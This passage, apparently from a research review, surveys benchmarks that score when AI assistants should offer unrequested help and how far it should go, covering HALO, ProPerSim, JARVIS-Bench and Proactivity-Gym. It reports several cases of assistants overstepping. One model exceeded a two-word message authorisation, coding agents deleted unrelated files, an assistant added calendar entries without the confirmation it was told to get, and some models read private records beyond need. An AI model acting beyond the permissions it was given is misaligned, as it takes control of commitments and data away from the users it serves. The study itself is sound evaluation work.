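| MOSS | 20% | 1.55 | 0.31 | 42% |
| Gemini Live | 17% | 1.53 | 0.26 | 24% |
| Qwen Omni | 31% | 1.39 | 0.43 | 50% |

Doubao gave the best warnings but missed about three-quarters of the risks. With silence counted as 0, GPT Realtime moves well ahead.

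A system that rarely speaks may also be speaking mainly in the easy scenes. In a second version of the test, a voice asks after each scene whether the system should step in. Doubao then answered in every risk scene, and its mean score fell from 1.88 to 1.13. GPT Realtime's mean score hardly changed (1.63 to 1.56). The versions aren't strictly comparable, because answering a question is a different task from giving an unprompted warning, but one would expect this drop if Doubao had been speaking mainly when the danger was obvious.

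GPT Realtime leads, but it also spoke in two-thirds of the scenes that called for silence. If risky and ordinary scenes were equally common, and each needless remark lost *c* points on the same scale, GPT Realtime would average 0.80 − 0.66*c* for each pair of one risky and one ordinary scene, and Doubao 0.45 − 0.22*c*. GPT Realtime would score higher as long as *c* was below about 0.8. With nine ordinary scenes for every risky one, that limit drops to about 0.09. Most shoppers would forgive a robot a few odd remarks if it stopped a child from falling, so 3 points for a perfect warning may be far too few.

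A score for restraint is just as misleading when a test reports it alone. *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention* (2026) reports that Dispider, a video assistant, made fewer unmatched remarks than its rivals in one test but had an F1 of 1.09% because it caught almost none of the right moments to speak. But Pei and colleagues found that more frequent intervention can lower acceptability.

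### Who sets the cost

An argues that the lack of a good measure is now the main obstacle to research on timing. A health app can decide at random whether to suggest a walk, count the user's steps over the next half hour, and learn after enough trials when suggestions work. For a general assistant, nobody has established what to measure after, for example, a reminder about an unfinished paper, so developers have no shared, validated reward for training the assistant's timing.

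An's proposed benchmark for intervention timing therefore includes the cost of interrupting as an explicit term. In a machine-scored trial on 131.5 hours of seeded labels, its measures distinguished between a set of reference strategies. This check is useful because a score that couldn't separate them would be worthless. But the measures can separate strategies even if the cost is wrong. With *c* at 2, the score in the invented example clearly separates the cautious assistant from the eager one, but it would still rank the wrong one higher for a user who hardly minds being interrupted.

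If a formula penalises interruptions, someone has to choose the size of the penalty. *PASK* (2026), which describes an assistant with a long-term memory, defines the assistant's goal as the value of help minus λ times the burden of interruption. A higher λ therefore makes the assistant stay silent more often. The assistant's maker could set λ, but makers have a commercial reason to keep it low if, as Siegler argues, unprompted help keeps people using these products. A benchmark's author could also set it, but would then be deciding how much strangers mind being disturbed.

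LookOut came with default values for each outcome, but users could enter their own or directly set the thresholds for asking and acting. Horvitz notes that a threshold chosen directly still implies a set of values. Somebody who wants to hear from an assistant only when it is at least 80% sure they want help is in effect treating an unwelcome offer as four times as bad as a welcome one is good, because 4/(1 + 4) = 0.8.

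Few people could confidently put a number on how much an unwanted offer bothers them, and the right number changes between a quiet evening and a deadline. An assistant that tries to learn it from dismissed offers can tell only that they were unwelcome, not how annoying they were. The harm from an interruption may also depend on how many came before it, since repeated interruptions can erode trust.

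A benchmark can report results for a range of penalties instead of choosing one. Fu and colleagues vary the penalty for missed help, plot each policy's net benefit over always staying silent against its false alarms, and report the area under the curve. That area is still a single number, and the weight of each penalty depends on the averaging. Publishing the curve, or just the penalty at which one assistant overtakes another, would let readers apply their own penalty. For the cautious and eager assistants, the crossover is at 0.5, so a user who knows whether their own penalty is higher or lower can choose between them, even though F1 ranks them as equal.

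## Scoring how far unrequested help should go

A single penalty for unwelcome offers counts a needless reminder and a needless payment as the same mistake. It also doesn't capture the problem with help that comes at the right moment but is too vague to use. HALO, which Pei and colleagues published in October 2026, replaces the single score with a human judgement of whether the help was acceptable and, if it wasn't, a diagnosis of what was wrong.

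HALO has two parts. HALO-Arena is the test environment, with 50 invented people and eight scenarios for each. HALO-8K is a set of 8,000 responses that ten models gave in those scenarios, with labels from 20 human annotators.

### Needs, checkpoints and levels

Each scenario develops one of four types of need. A dependency is a missing prerequisite for something the user plans to do. A blockage stops an activity that has already begun. A risk is a possible harm that hasn't happened yet, and an opportunity is an optional benefit that the user can miss without harm. For somebody planning a trip, an expired passport would be a dependency, a booking site that rejects their card would be a blockage, a forecast storm would be a risk, and a cheaper fare would be an opportunity.

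Each scenario unfolds in four to six events across apps such as email, calendar, chat and a wallet. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the scenarios. To make timing testable, its instructions required each scenario to include at least one early point when help would be premature and at least one later point when it would be too late. The best response also had to depend on a fact found only in a database or text file, so an assistant that reads only the events will miss that fact.

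The software stops the scenario after one of the events, at a point Pei and colleagues call a checkpoint. It shows the assistant the events so far and lets it search the records any number of times. The assistant then gives one final command or does nothing. Every checkpoint starts from a fresh copy of the environment, so nothing the assistant did earlier carries over.

The final command determines the action level:

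- **Observation (level 0):** the assistant watches or reads records, and does nothing else.
- **Attention (level 1):** it points something out, for example by notifying the user or flagging an email.
- **Preparation (level 2):** it gets something ready without committing the user, such as a draft message.
- **Execution (level 3):** it changes the user's commitments or affects other people, for example by sending the message or making a payment.

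Researchers used similar scales before language models became standard for this work. *Does It Affect You?* (2022) describes a robot tutor that could announce that a hint was available, give the hint unasked, or make the decision for the student. A higher level in HALO isn't a better one, and one level can cover very different actions. For example, creating a calendar event and paying a bill are both executions, but only the first is easy to undo.

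The annotator sees the events so far, the records the assistant retrieved, its response and the result. After rejecting an intervention, the annotator labels faults in timing ("premature" or "belated") separately from faults in intensity ("insufficient" or "excessive"). Help is excessive if it went beyond what the evidence or the user's permission supported. A response can have both kinds of fault, or neither if the annotator rejected it for another reason, such as irrelevance. Annotators accept silence when restraint was right, and label it only as "inaction" when the assistant should have helped.

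### A message limited to two words

In one family scenario, the stored authorisation allows the assistant to send a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 5.5 both searched the records and found this restriction. Qwen3.8-27B sent only the two words, and the annotator accepted this. Claude Opus 5.5 added a name, a location and a request about Saturday morning, and the annotator rejected the message as excessive.

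Both responses are executions, so the action level alone can't distinguish them. Someone who saw only the two messages might well prefer Claude's, which gives the recipient much more information. The annotator could tell that Claude's message went too far because the permission was on the screen. As in PrefEval, knowing what the user wanted didn't guarantee that the model would follow it.

In a household scenario, GPT-OSS-20B had the opposite fault of helping too little. Its reminder suggested freeing the stuck panel and gave no usable service contact. The annotator accepted Gemini 3.8 Flash's notification, which passed on a stored instruction not to pry and explained how to arrange a service visit.

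### What the annotators rejected

The annotators accepted 55.3% of all responses. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, at 72.88%. The table shows seven of the ten models, and each figure is a percentage of that model's 800 responses.

| Model | Accepted | Stayed silent | Inaction | Premature | Insufficient | Excessive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 72.9 | 30.1 | 7.4 | 10.5 | 2.6 | 7.0 |
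| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.8 | 31.8 | 6.8 | 10.9 | 2.0 | 8.4 |
| Grok 4.7 | 65.3 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 21.4 | 3.3 | 14.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.8 | 3.9 | 0.1 | 27.6 | 4.6 | 19.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 55.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 25.4 | 5.5 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 41.5 | 20.6 | 9.6 | 22.5 | 13.0 | 11.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.4 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 27.8 | 17.4 | 17.3 |

Flash's lead over Claude comes to 25 responses out of 800, which is too few to be confident about first place.

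Pei and colleagues' main finding is that assistants err mostly by doing too much. Of the 3,575 rejected responses, 2,188 (61.20%) were premature, excessive or both. These faults account for more than half of the rejections for every type of need and in all ten areas of life the scenarios cover. When the results are split by model, they account for more than half for only six of the ten.

That figure combines acting too soon with going too far, but the published rates make it possible to separate them. Annotators called 1,763 responses premature and 1,177 excessive, so 752 were both. Most of the excessive responses were therefore also premature, and only 425, or 12% of all rejections, were excessive without being premature.

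The amount of premature help also depends on how many early checkpoints a benchmark contains. Qwen3.8-27B intervened at all but three of the 800 checkpoints, and annotators called a quarter of its responses premature, so roughly a quarter of the checkpoints presumably came too early for help. As with ProAgentBench, moments that call for no help probably make up a much larger share of an ordinary day. Pei and colleagues don't present their mix of needs as typical of everyday life, so the 61.20% figure applies to this set of checkpoints, not to assistants in general use.

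### How silence affects the scores

Annotators judged both Gemini models at 623 shared checkpoints, with one person assessing both responses at each checkpoint. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened at 180 more checkpoints than Gemini 3.8 Flash, a difference of 28.89 percentage points, and its acceptance rate was 14.77 points lower. It had 37 more accepted interventions than Flash but 129 fewer accepted silences, which left it with 92 fewer accepted responses overall.

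An assistant that intervenes more often can still score higher. At 201 shared checkpoints, Qwen3.8-27B's intervention rate was 27.36 points higher than that of the smaller, older Qwen3.5-9B, and its acceptance rate was 14.43 points higher. Extra interventions were less likely to lower the smaller model's score, because nearly half of its decisions to stay silent were wrong (77 of 165, compared with 59 of 241 for Flash).

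Neither comparison isolates the effect of intervening more often, because the models differ in other ways. Flash averaged 4.2 rounds of searching the records before responding, compared with 1.9 for 3.1 Pro, so it may have been better at detecting when no help was needed.

The inaction column can also mislead. An assistant can make this error only by staying silent, and HALO reports it as a share of all responses, so an assistant that almost always offers help gets a low rate even if the help is bad. Qwen3.8-27B stayed silent three times and was right each time, so its rate is 0%, even though annotators rejected 45% of its responses. A fairer rate would divide the wrong silences by the number of checkpoints that called for help, but HALO's annotators judged responses and didn't label the checkpoints.

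### Reminders that do too little, actions that do too much

Annotators rejected 991 well-timed interventions. Of the 623 that only drew the user's attention to something, 52.81% did too little, while 76.28% of the 312 that carried out an action did too much.

Among the cases where well-timed help was rejected, the help did too little in at least 329 and too much in at most 306, even if every rejected preparation went too far. So an assistant that had learned when to speak would still have at least as much trouble doing enough as holding back.

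When a reminder was insufficient, a better reminder would usually have been enough. For 69.6% of insufficient reminders, annotators accepted another model's response at the same checkpoint that also only alerted the user. The insufficient reminders often lacked information. Annotators accepted 59.0% of alerts when the assistant had read something from the database or files, but 40.8% when it hadn't. Part of that gap arises because better models read more. When Pei and colleagues compared responses at the same checkpoint and adjusted for the model, the gap shrank to about nine percentage points.

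Of the excessive executions, 74.8% had an accepted counterpart at a lower level, so a draft or a notification would often have been enough. However, HALO leaves out the middle course of asking for permission and then acting on the answer, because an assistant can message the user but never gets a reply.

### How reliable one annotator's verdict is

Only one person judged each response. The annotators had a briefing and a practice run, but the paper doesn't report how often two of them would agree. The same annotator judged all the models' responses in a given scenario, which is a sensible precaution because a harsh annotator then lowers every model's score there. This doesn't show whether a second person would have called the same reminder premature.

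The paper reports agreement data only for the scenarios. Two reviewers checked each one for sound timing, evidence and permissions, and voted to approve, revise or reject it. They cast the same vote on 230 of 400 scenarios (57.5%), which is no better than the 60% or so expected by chance given how often they used each option. A third reviewer settled many of the split votes, and the researchers revised 111 scenarios, so the final versions should be better than the votes suggest. But the low agreement is still a concern for the annotators' judgments, because the reviewers were assessing much the same things.

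Other studies suggest that people agree moderately about whether an assistant should step in. In *Agent-Initiated Interaction in Phone UI Automation*, a 2025 study of phone assistants, two annotators judged at each step whether the assistant needed to involve the user, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.64. In *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), three computer-science students decided whether an assistant should take a proposed action, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.543 for acting versus not acting and 0.437 for all four options, both below the customary minimum of 0.667.

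Agreement can fall sharply when raters have to judge how good the help is. Levy, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Asking for What Was Never Requested*, found that two raters largely agreed on whether a question reached a need the user hadn't stated (kappa = 0.76) but agreed much less on which of two questions was better (0.24). HALO's intensity labels seem closer to the second kind of judgement.

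Pei and colleagues also trained two small language models on 7,600 of the labelled responses and tested how well they predicted the verdicts on the other 400. After training, the larger model's accuracy rose from 48.5% to 56.0%, and the smaller one's from 51.25% to 54.75%. A judge that accepted everything would be right about 55% of the time if those 400 resembled the rest. Both models got worse at predicting the timing and intensity labels. The models may have been too small, or the labels may vary too much between annotators for any judge to learn them well.

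Premature responses outnumber belated ones by almost three to one, so random disagreement between annotators wouldn't overturn the main pattern. A shared preference is more worrying. The annotators had broadly similar backgrounds, and if they dislike interruptions more than most people do, they will have called too many responses premature.

Pochampally's students give some reason to suspect that other people would be more tolerant. Twelve of the matched pairs in *DelegationBench* show the same action once when the user asked for it and once when the user asked for something narrower. The share of student votes for going ahead fell from 80.6% when the action was requested to 52.8% when it wasn't. Ten language models judging the same pairs were much stricter, with their rates of going ahead falling by 78 to 100 percentage points.

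GPT-4o erred in the other direction on ProactiveBench, approving every needless offer. The wording of the question may explain some of the difference, because Pochampally found that rephrasing a question without changing its meaning could change how often one model chose to act by up to 52.5 points. A model that judges proposed actions strictly may also not show the same restraint when it acts. All ten models asked the user less often when they carried out a task than when they judged a proposed action, and for one of them the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%.

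HALO's annotators judged help meant for invented people, so HALO doesn't measure how users react to receiving it. Psychological research summarised in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) suggests that unrequested help can make people feel that the helper doubts their competence, which may lead them to reject it. An annotator judging whether a reminder would be useful to someone else won't feel that. HALO also doesn't measure whether help reaches the depth a particular user prefers. Oh and colleagues tested this by having people choose between two assistants.

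### Excess in other tests

Assistants also do more than the user asked in tests that don't use HALO's annotators. *OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models requests such as "check my balance" and used a program to compare the tools they called with the smallest set needed. The models made about 0.7 unnecessary calls per request, for example to look up the transaction history. Because this minimum is deliberately strict, the researchers asked people to judge 340 of the extra calls. These judges considered 71.2% unwanted and 11.8% wanted, and were neutral about the rest. The unwanted share was 93.3% for precise requests and 63.9% for vague ones, where the extra information was more likely to be useful.

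*OverAct* and HALO measure different kinds of excess. *OverAct* penalises an assistant for reading more of the user's private records than it needs. HALO has no such penalty, and more reading is associated with better reminders there. An assistant could search all of a family's files before sending the reminder "kitchen sneakers" and still get full credit from HALO. Anyone combining the two tests would have to decide how much extra reading of private records to accept for a better reminder.

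Coding agents also overstep, at least when their limits aren't stated. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang et al., 2026) describes agents that delete unrelated files during harmless tasks. Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt stated what it was allowed to do, but it did in 17.1% of the same scenarios without that statement. A benchmark that states the limits may therefore miss the problem. HALO's prompt does tell every model to intervene only when help is useful now, but it also introduces the model as a proactive agent, which may encourage it to act.

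Noticing that a request is faulty and noticing that nobody needs help yet appear to be separate skills. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the first with 263 pairs of explicit requests. The assistant should carry out one version in each pair and decline or query the other, for instance because its instructions conflict. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first of 17 models, handling both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs, but in HALO it had among the highest rates of premature and excessive help.

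The evidence of excessive help comes mainly from assistants that interrupt, act or open records without a request. In ProactBench, by contrast, Harfi and colleagues found that most models added too little after a finished task and that raters usually preferred more. The user in ProactBench is already talking to the assistant, and an extra suggestion takes only a few seconds to read. The closest equivalent in HALO is a well-timed reminder, and those reminders also tended to offer too little.

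### What a one-sided criterion would make of the same responses

ETAPP's proactivity criterion measures whether the assistant took meaningful steps beyond the user's instructions. No one has scored HALO's responses with such a criterion, but the published error rates allow a rough estimate of how they might score.

A mild version would penalise only inaction and insufficient help. A harsher one would give no credit for silence, only for intervening and helping enough. The table shows how five of the ten models would rank.

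| Model | Rank by human verdict | Only too little counts against it | Silence also earns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Grok 4.7 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6 | 3 | 1 |

Under the harsher version, Qwen3.8-27B, the model that almost never stayed silent, would come first. GPT-OSS-20B, which the annotators rated worst, would come seventh, Flash would come eighth, and Claude would come last.

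A real judge would probably do better than this. It could mark down an irrelevant or unauthorised extra for not being "meaningful", and complete silence would rarely be right in ETAPP, because its tasks all begin with a request. The risk is greater if a developer uses such a criterion to train an assistant that speaks unprompted. Silence would then earn no reward, even on the 182 occasions when annotators agreed with Flash's decision to do nothing, so training would push the model towards speaking then too.

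## Simulated users, real users and effects over several days

HALO's annotators judged help for fictional people, and only at the moment the assistant gave it. A score could instead be based on the judgement of a simulated user who spends days with the assistant, the judgement of a real person who noted when they wanted help, or the results of the help weeks later.

### A simulated resident who rates every suggestion

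In *ProPerSim*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) built a simulated home where a language model plays the only resident. They created 32 residents from combinations of high and low scores on five personality traits, and gave each an age, a background, interests, habits and long-term goals. The resident plans each day hour by hour and can change the plan as things happen.

Every 2.5 simulated minutes, the assistant sees what the resident is doing and writes two candidate responses, one of which may be to recommend nothing. A judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scores both from the resident's point of view, and the software stores them as a pair, with the better one marked. At the end of each simulated day, the researchers train the assistant on 200 of the stored pairs, which makes it more likely to produce responses like those that scored well. The updated assistant then starts the next day.

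The judge gives one point for each of four criteria: the content fits the resident's preferences, the number of recommendations is right, the timing suits the resident, and the tone is appropriate and safe. Each resident has their own version of these criteria. For example, John Lin, an interior designer, wants design ideas during creative breaks, nothing during breakfast or evening journaling, and about two recommendations every two to three hours.

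Kim and colleagues drew up ten candidate criteria with a language model, then asked 353 people recruited online which ones they considered necessary. They dropped the two that fewer than half chose, including one that recommendations should not needlessly disrupt the user's concentration or current activity. The criteria for timing and frequency partly cover this, but people may care less about interruptions when filling in a survey than when they are being interrupted.

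Over 14 simulated days, the average score rose from about 2.2 to 3.3 out of 4. The assistant made 24 recommendations an hour at first, speaking at every opportunity, and about six an hour by the end. Kim and colleagues call the lower rate more realistic, but it still amounts to about 96 recommendations in a 16-hour day, at least six times too many for John Lin.

The way silence was scored may be part of the reason. Recommending nothing earned an average of about 0.61 points for personal preference, compared with 0.83 for the trained assistant's recommendations. An assistant that learned to speak less therefore gained points for frequency and timing but lost some for preference.

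Kim and colleagues checked the simulation with graduate students. Ten rated the residents' daily routines 8.25 out of 10 for naturalness and 8.02 for fit with the persona. Three read the judge's scores and reasons and found 90.5% of the evaluations reasonable. This last result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people can accept a well-argued score that they wouldn't have given themselves.

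The judge that supplied the training signal also produced the final scores, so the improvement shows that the assistant learned what this judge rewards. It learned some residents' preferences much better than others'. Scores reached about 3.8 for the easiest resident, who liked philosophical prompts and imaginative writing topics. They stayed around 2.5 for the hardest, who wanted analytical material between 6 and 9 a.m. and introspective material after 9 p.m. Real people's preferences are probably more like the hardest resident's, and less neatly written down.

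### What a phone user did next

*FingerTip 20K* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) draws on records of real people's phone use instead of an invented resident. An assistant can be tested on predicting what the user will do next by comparing its prediction with the record. However, what a user did next is not necessarily what they wanted the assistant to do.

Suppose a user opens a food-delivery app at seven most evenings. An assistant that offers to order dinner at seven will match the record of the user's actions, although the user was about to order anyway and may enjoy choosing. If the same user forgets to renew a prescription, the record contains no renewal, so a reminder would count as a wrong prediction even though it might be the most useful help of the week.

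Records also include people's workarounds. If a user spends 20 minutes searching old emails for a form, an assistant might correctly predict another search, but the user wanted the form. A log can show which tasks a person does, and even how they like to do them, without showing which ones they would hand over to an assistant.

### Users who noted when they wanted help

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Personal Intelligence Agents on Long-Horizon Real-User Daily Traces*, argue that tests such as FingerTip 20K often define proactivity from the system's side. In their benchmark, JARVIS-Bench, participants themselves recorded when they could have used help and why. Seventy people enrolled and used a phone-friendly web app to log meals, work, travel, shopping, sleep and other activities. The benchmark includes data from 42 of them, with 28 to 44 days of records each. They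 also answered 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences.

In the test of proactive help, a model receives a set of entries from one day and the user's history up to the day before. For each entry, it must decide whether the user would benefit from help and give a reason. The researchers compare its decisions with the participant's own flags, and GPT-5 judges whether its reasons match the ones the participant wrote.

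This makes the judge's task manageable, because it compares two written reasons rather than guessing what somebody would like. On 48 samples, the judge agreed with the majority of five human annotators at a kappa of 0.91, while the annotators agreed with one another at 0.86.

The test is much smaller than the benchmark as a whole. It covers 15 users and 254 moments, because it uses only entries with photographs from days on which the participant gave a reason for wanting help. Participants wanted help at 111 of those moments, or 44%, whereas they flagged only about 5% of all their real entries. An assistant that always offered help would have an F1 of

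2 × 111 / (254 + 111) = 60.8%

Four of the ten models tested scored below that when they read the entries as text. The best, Qwen3.6-35B, reached an F1 of 70.5%, but its reasons matched the participants' at only 27.0% of the moments when they wanted help, or 30 of the 111. GPT-5 had a lower F1, 64.3%, but its reasons matched at 43 of those moments. A test of timing alone would therefore rank Qwen3.6-35B above GPT-5, even though it offered the wrong help more often.

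A few people also contributed many of the moments, which affects the ranking. When every user counts equally, Qwen's F1 falls from 70.5% to 45.1%, and GPT-5-Nano, a small model that was last on the pooled score, comes first with 52.1%. With 15 users, both rankings are weak evidence of how well a model would serve a new user.

The participants' flags are better evidence of a need than an annotator's guess. But like ProAgentBench's records of chatbot use, they miss needs that people didn't notice and don't show whether people would have welcomed an offer. Participants may also have been too busy to flag some of the needs they did notice.

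### How real the real histories are

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether models could infer the participants' survey answers from their histories. Across 54 models, average accuracy was 34.8% with no information about the user and 47.2% with the full history. Guessing would score 25%. Adding the user's profile raised the average by only another 3.5 points. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, reached 55.0% with the history alone and 73.2% when it also had the profile and a deliberately vague summary of the survey answers.

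About half of the entries in each history are synthetic, however. A language model wrote them to fill gaps between the real ones. It worked from the same kind of summary of the participant's answers, with instructions to plant clues to their preferences in everyday behaviour. Participants then reviewed a sample and confirmed that the result seemed like a plausible stretch of their lives. (Eight people didn't confirm it, and the researchers excluded them.)

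The researchers removed the synthetic entries for four models. The table compares those results with the scores for no history and for the full history.

| Model | No history | Real entries only | Real and synthetic entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 34.7% | 38.1% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 36.0% | 38.6% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.8% | 38.7% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 35.2% | 30.8% | 32.8% |

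For Gemini 3 Pro, the real entries alone added 3.4 points and the synthetic ones another 11.0, so about three-quarters of the gain came from invented events. These figures give reason to doubt Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the synthetic entries add density to a signal that is already there. The survey answers came from real people, but most of the evidence that let the stronger models infer them was synthetic. The flags for proactive help are all real, so that test is more convincing despite its small size.

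### Ten scenarios that last a week or more

JARVIS-Bench can't show what happens after an assistant helps, because its records are already complete. In Proactivity-Gym, the assistant's actions change what happens next. Its ten scenarios each cover 7 to 10 simulated days. For example, if the assistant orders Jordan's monitor on Tuesday, a delivery arrives on Friday with the wrong cable in the box, creating a task that wouldn't otherwise arise.

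Every scenario has three versions of the user, each with different rules for approving requests. A language model writes the user's replies, but a program with fixed rules decides whether to approve, refuse or postpone each request. The model only puts that decision into words, so it can't grant permission by accident.

Oh and colleagues tested nine models with three harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools and memory. Not every model ran with every harness, which left 23 combinations. Each combination went through every scenario three times with each version of the user, making 90 runs. The researchers scored four things separately:

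- **Capability**, from 0 to 100, measures whether the assistant recognised the need and did the work well. Programs check which records it read, what it produced and whether it met explicit constraints, and judges assess accuracy and completeness.
- **Timing** is the share of runs in which the assistant dealt with an urgent task first and explicitly postponed a competing one.
- **Depth match** is the share of tasks on which the assistant went exactly as far as the user wanted.
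- **Judged trust**, from 1 to 5, is the average of the judges' ratings of how far this user would trust the assistant.

On Tuesday morning, for example, Jordan has 20 minutes to talk. Reviewing the monitor purchase takes 10 minutes and discussing the warranty takes 20. Orders close at noon, but Jordan can add warranty cover within 30 days. The assistant passes the timing test if it raises the purchase now and says the warranty can wait. It fails if it raises the purchase but never mentions the warranty, although Jordan might not mind.

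The timing scores are low largely because of that strict rule. Across all 23 combinations, the assistants chose the right task to do first 44.3% of the time but explicitly postponed the other only 10.8% of the time. The table shows six of the combinations.

| Model and harness | Capability | Timing | Depth match | Judged trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 67.4 | 62.2% | 50.5% | 4.15 |
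| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 62.7 | 41.1% | 54.3% | 4.35 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenClaw | 57.4 | 25.6% | 51.6% | 3.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, OpenClaw | 56.7 | 19.4% | 50.2% | 3.86 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B, OpenClaw | 44.6 | 7.2% | 46.6% | 3.52 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B, Codex | 14.4 | 0.6% | 44.0% | 2.13 |

Across individual runs, capability correlated only weakly with timing (0.31) and depth match (0.34), so a developer can't assume that a more capable assistant will also wait or ask at the right times. Raising GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning from none to the highest setting increased its capability from 50.0 to 58.9, but its depth match only from 51.2% to 53.9%. Switching Opus from the Claude Code harness to OpenClaw raised its timing score by 21 points but lowered its depth match by nearly four.

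### What the trust judges rewarded

Judged trust correlated much more strongly with capability (0.70) than with depth match (0.23), which measures respect for the user's limits. In a linear fit, capability alone accounts for about 49% of the variation in trust, and depth match alone for about 5%. In the table, the smallest Qwen model and Opus on OpenClaw differ by only 6.5 points in depth match but by two full points in judged trust.

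The judges' instructions help explain this. Two models, Qwen 3.8-27B and Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored each run without being told which assistant had produced it, and the researchers averaged their scores. For capability and timing, a judge had to support its scores with short quotations from the log, and the researchers checked that these were genuine. In the capability prompt, they also instructed the judge never to take marks off because the assistant acted at the wrong depth or failed to ask permission. This is a sensible guard against the halo effect that may have affected ETAPP's judge.

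The judges rated trust using the user's persona and everything the user had seen so far. They scored how understandable, competent and reliable the assistant seemed, how attached the user would feel to it, and how much faith the user would have in it in new situations. Because one rating was for competence, some correlation between trust and capability was built in. The judges' prompt included an instruction to respect the exact scope of each approval or refusal, but none of the five ratings covered whether the assistant had kept within it. They may have been able to recognise an overstep but had no criterion that made them look for one, as with the missed weaknesses in Asgari and colleagues' security reports.

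The two judges' trust scores had a correlation of 0.89, but this doesn't show that either judge's scores were accurate, because both had the same instructions. Their timing verdicts matched in 89.7% of runs, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.44 because most runs failed. Gemini also gave much higher completeness scores, with an average of 0.35 out of 1 compared with Qwen's 0.18. Averaging the two judges' scores makes the ranking more stable, but the absolute scores still depend on which judges the researchers chose.

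The weak correlation shows that the judges tolerated mismatches in general, not that they specifically forgave assistants for going too far, because the depth score doesn't separate going too far from doing too little. Doing too little was very common. On tasks that the user had delegated, the assistants made no valid attempt to act in 77.2% of cases, and even Opus held back in 46.0%. Some of the mismatches the judges tolerated were needless requests for approval.

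### How people reacted to one overstep

Oh and colleagues also asked 30 people, most of them students and all familiar with language models, to read logs and imagine being the user. In one log, the user is taking a language class and tells the assistant to always get confirmation before adding a review session or reminder. On day 2, the assistant proposes a session, waits for approval and adds it. On day 4, it adds a session and a reminder without asking, then reports what it did. The slot is free and the details are correct.

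Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 after days 2, 4 and 7. Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points when an assistant went against a user preference it had followed earlier, and rose by only 1.27 when it followed the preference again. In logs where the assistant behaved well, then badly once, then well again, average trust began at 4.43 and recovered only to 3.43, even though participants rated the final action 4.71 for appropriateness. One participant wrote that an assistant has to behave well for a long time after one wrong action.

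People also objected more to an assistant that acted without permission than to one that asked needlessly. In some comparisons, one assistant followed the user's rule but left out a detail, while the other did complete work but broke the rule. When the rule was to ask first, 68.3% chose the assistant that followed it. When the rule was to go ahead without asking, only 15.0% chose the assistant that followed it, and the rest preferred the one that asked needlessly but did complete work.

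People will overlook many of the kinds of mismatch seen in the simulation in exchange for better work, so the judges may have been partly right to tolerate them. Tolerating actions taken without the approval they needed would clearly be wrong. To find out how wrong, researchers would need the judges to rate the same logs as the participants, with and without the overstep. Oh and colleagues' comparison is indirect because the judges rated assistants whose work varied greatly in quality, while the participants rated logs in which the outcome was always correct.

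The questionnaire may have made trust drop more than it would in real life. The log repeated the user's rule, a question after each trust rating asked whether asking first or going ahead had been appropriate, and the survey page displayed the participant's earlier rating. A busy user might not notice an extra calendar entry, or might be pleased to find it. But participants read a simulated week as part of a survey that took 40 to 60 minutes, and someone whose own calendar kept changing could become more annoyed than they did.

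Their verdicts seem to reflect the user's stated rule and not just their own taste. When the quality of the work was equal, they chose the assistant that followed the rule in 85.7% of comparisons where they shared the user's preference and 90.6% where they didn't, so people can apparently judge for someone else when they know what that person wants.

The study also supports scoring when an assistant works. Only 26.7% of responses accepted correct help that competed with the user's current task, but 97.8% accepted overnight work that would need correcting in the morning. Even when immediate help delayed nothing and took ten minutes to review, 64.4% preferred the overnight version. A test that scores only the finished work would rank the imperfect overnight draft below the correct help.

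### Checking a judge against sales

All of these verdicts are opinions or predictions about help. Researchers can also test a scoring method's criterion validity, meaning whether high scores go with good results. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* for a Chinese matchmaking platform, where consultants sell memberships to parents seeking partners for their adult children.

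The researchers took 60 conversations between human consultants and parents, 25 of which had led to a payment. Claude Opus 4.6 scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on seven criteria. The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between each score and whether the parent had paid.

| Criterion | Correlation with payment |
|---|---|
| Finding out what the user needs | 0.37 |
| Pacing (when to advance and when to pause) | 0.35 |
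| Empathy | 0.18 |
| Product accuracy | 0.16 |
| Handling objections | 0.14 |
| Consistency with the brand | 0.14 |
| Remembering the conversation | 0.02 |
| Weighted total | 0.27 |

Only the first two remained statistically significant after correction for testing seven criteria. The association with pacing also remained after the researchers controlled for conversation length. The total was more weakly associated with payment than either of these criteria alone, apparently because it included criteria unrelated to payment, although 60 conversations are too few to establish that difference firmly.

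The researchers then changed the weights to 40% for pacing and zero for memory, which raised the correlation from 0.27 to 0.35. They had chosen these weights after a pilot on other conversations, which reduces the risk of fitting them to chance patterns in the data. They also tried setting the weights on three-quarters of the 60 conversations and testing them on the rest, and did this four times. The average correlation was 0.29, compared with 0.18 for equal weights. With only 15 conversations in each test group, the results varied widely.

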